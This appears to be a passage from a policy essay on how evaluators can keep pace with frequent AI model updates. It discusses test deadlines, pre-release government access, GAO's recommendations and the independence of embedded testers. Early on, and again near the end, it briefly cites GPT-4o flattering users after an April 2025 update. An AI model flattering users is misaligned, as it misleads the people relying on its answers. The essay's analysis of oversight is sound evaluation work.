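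Thirty days is long enough to run a regression set, attack the safeguards for several days and try the model with one unit for a week. It is also long enough for the public to find some faults, as when users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of the April 2025 update. Other problems take longer to surface. Anthropic took 35 days to announce its first serving fault of August 2025. The public also doesn't use the military's tools, data or networks, so it can't find the faults that arise there.

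Delay can be riskier than hasty testing, depending on what people use the model for. If attackers already have a new model that can find flaws in software, defenders may be safer with a hastily tested copy than with none. That argument doesn't apply to an agent that helps choose targets, where the old model still works and a regression could kill someone. The memorandum covers both office work and agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, yet it sets one deadline for all new models. Matching the level of testing to each use would let the department move quickly where a failure would do little harm.

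### Government access before release

Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by starting before the release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.

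The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which may itself happen before public release. They are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but companies argued that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

The order rules out a mandatory licence, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the resulting framework is voluntary in name only. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the administration finalised the framework in August and had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was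 still unclear which models the framework covered.

With a head start of 30 days, the eight-week tests of Opus in the table would have ended 26 days after each launch, and customers would have had a current report on 125 of the 229 days instead of 19. But the framework has a much narrower purpose than an operational test. It wouldn't cover an update that made the model flatter users or broke a working function unless the model was also very capable at cyber tasks.

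The two 30-day periods could also run consecutively. If the government's testers had a model for 30 days before its public release, and the Department of War then used its full 30 days, the testers would have 60 days, enough for an eight-week evaluation. Neither the memorandum nor the executive order connects the two periods.

### Five ways to keep up

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
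| Test every nth version in full | Fewer full tests, so less than testing them all | Faults in skipped versions reach users |
| Embed testers with developers | Testers' time throughout development | Testers may end up judging their own advice |
| Share the developer's data | Little, once a contract requires it | The developer chose what to test and record |
| Automate the tests | High at first, then low for each run | Misses whatever nobody thought to measure |
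| Hold each release until it has been tested | Every improvement arrives later | Repairs wait too, and testers come under pressure to hurry |

If a developer releases a version every four weeks and each test takes eight weeks, testing every second version halves the work. A fault in a tested version is then reported eight weeks after release. A fault introduced in a skipped version is reported after 12 weeks, provided it is still present in the next version. Evaluators can shorten both delays by warning the developer and users as soon as they confirm a serious fault. Air Force test officials told GAO that programmes had traditionally received findings only after the testers signed their report.

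The developer shouldn't know far in advance which versions evaluators will skip, or its managers could save the riskiest changes for those. Evaluators could test a random selection of versions, plus any version with a high-risk change.

Developers' data can save evaluators from repeating work, but only if it arrives in time. Air Force officials said that their testers rely on acquisition staff to obtain data and models through the contract, and that in some cases this took an extra year of negotiation with the contractor. A housing association buying an AI assistant should therefore ask in the contract for the result of every test item as well as the overall scores. It should still run some tests of its own, because the developer may not have tested some cases, such as angry letters.

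Testing is easiest to automate for AI systems, but automation can help with weapons too. The Army's test command has digital models of its vehicle ranges, which let it run far more trials than a real range could and vary the weather. Automated tests must be kept up to date, as the F-35 simulator shows. A test that falls several versions behind the product can delay an evaluation as much as a shortage of staff can.

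Holding a release until it has been tested gives users the strongest protection. With enough evaluators, it needn't reduce how often the developer releases new versions. Two teams could test alternate versions, and a new one would still come out every four weeks, but users would get each version eight weeks after the developer finished it. That is a long time to wait for a repair to a leak of tenants' medical details, so the evaluator and developer would need to agree on an exception for urgent repairs, with a full test afterwards.

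#### GAO's recommendations

GAO's December 2025 report combines three of these remedies. It compares the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which develop products in short cycles and test throughout. Its 13 recommendations come down to three changes:

- Testers should help write each programme's acquisition strategy, which settles early on what data and tools the contractor must hand over.
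- Testing should proceed in cycles, with developmental and operational testers working together and using "digital twins", computer models that stay matched to the real system.
- Test plans should include an agreement on how users will give feedback throughout.

The department accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Army and Air Force agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them, although the Air Force thought its policy already met some of them. The department's central offices agreed that testers should help with acquisition strategies but said test policy couldn't require this until acquisition policy did, and they accepted a separate recommendation to change the acquisition policy. The Navy preferred to wait for that change. It rejected the recommended user agreements because its rules already call for collaboration with fleet operators. GAO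 replied that collaboration on the test's measures is not the same as continuous feedback.

The department's written agreement may change little in practice. Nearly half of the programmes that GAO examined had not asked testers for advice on their acquisition strategies. In November 2025, the month the department sent its replies, Hegseth ordered it to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not assess how the order would fit with what the department had agreed to do.

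#### A timetable for one product

The remedies work best together. Suppose the housing association's assistant gets an update every month, and a full evaluation takes one team eight weeks. Testing every update in full would take 96 team-weeks a year, but one team has at most 52.

Instead, the developer could hold each update for a week while the evaluator runs the automated set, including the sealed tasks, and a few housing officers try whatever has changed. Twice a year, the evaluator would also run a full evaluation, starting with an early copy from the developer if possible. Together, these would take 28 team-weeks. High-risk changes would add to that total, because the association would hold them back until they passed a full test.

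The full report would still describe an old version by the time it was finished. But the evaluator could spend the last two days repeating every failed test, and a sample of the passed ones, on the version then in use, and report which faults remained. This wouldn't catch every new fault, but it would stop the developer from dismissing the whole report as out of date.

### What testers give up by joining the developers

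An embedded tester can learn about a change on the day an engineer makes it and find faults while they are still easy to repair. F-35 operational testers worked this way on the 30R08 software for most of fiscal 2025 and found serious faults before any squadron received it.

That help also used time and aircraft the testers needed for their own work. At the end of the year, DOT&E still couldn't judge how effective 30R08 would be in combat. An organisation that embeds its only evaluators can likewise improve its product but end up without an independent assessment of it.

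Embedded testers may also become less independent. A tester whose suggested repair was adopted will find it awkward to report that it failed. Testers who know what the developers intended may overlook a confusing answer that would mislead a housing officer. Developers who work beside the testers every day can also learn what the sealed tasks are like, even if nobody shows them a question.

Funding can weaken testers' independence even when no one interferes in a test. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on the programmes they test to pay for digital tools. A programme manager who is short of funds can therefore limit what testers can find by spending the money elsewhere. An AI company has similar influence over an outside evaluator if it supplies the access, the computing power and the fee.

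Testers' rank also matters. Before the reorganisation, the Pentagon test office had senior civilian deputies with roughly the standing of a two-star general, according to Military Times. A letter from Senator Warren's office quotes GAO's finding that their removal contributed to how the services viewed the office's relevance to decisions. Similarly, OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 but had no authority to delay it.

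Finally, a tester who works under the developer's terms may not be free to publish. Under the June executive order, the government's access to a model can come with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how to misuse an unreleased model would help attackers. But if the agreement covers everything the testers find, customers won't learn about ordinary regressions.

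None of GAO's 13 recommendations includes a safeguard against these losses. The simplest safeguard is to divide the testers into two groups. One works with the developers, sees each change early and helps to fix faults. The other keeps the sealed tasks, gets its budget from someone other than the developer, and writes the final report without needing the developer's permission. The first group can share its records with the second but has no say in the report's conclusions.

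A single housing association couldn't afford both groups, but several associations that use the same assistant could share the cost of the second. They could also take turns lending it a few housing officers who had never worked with the developer.
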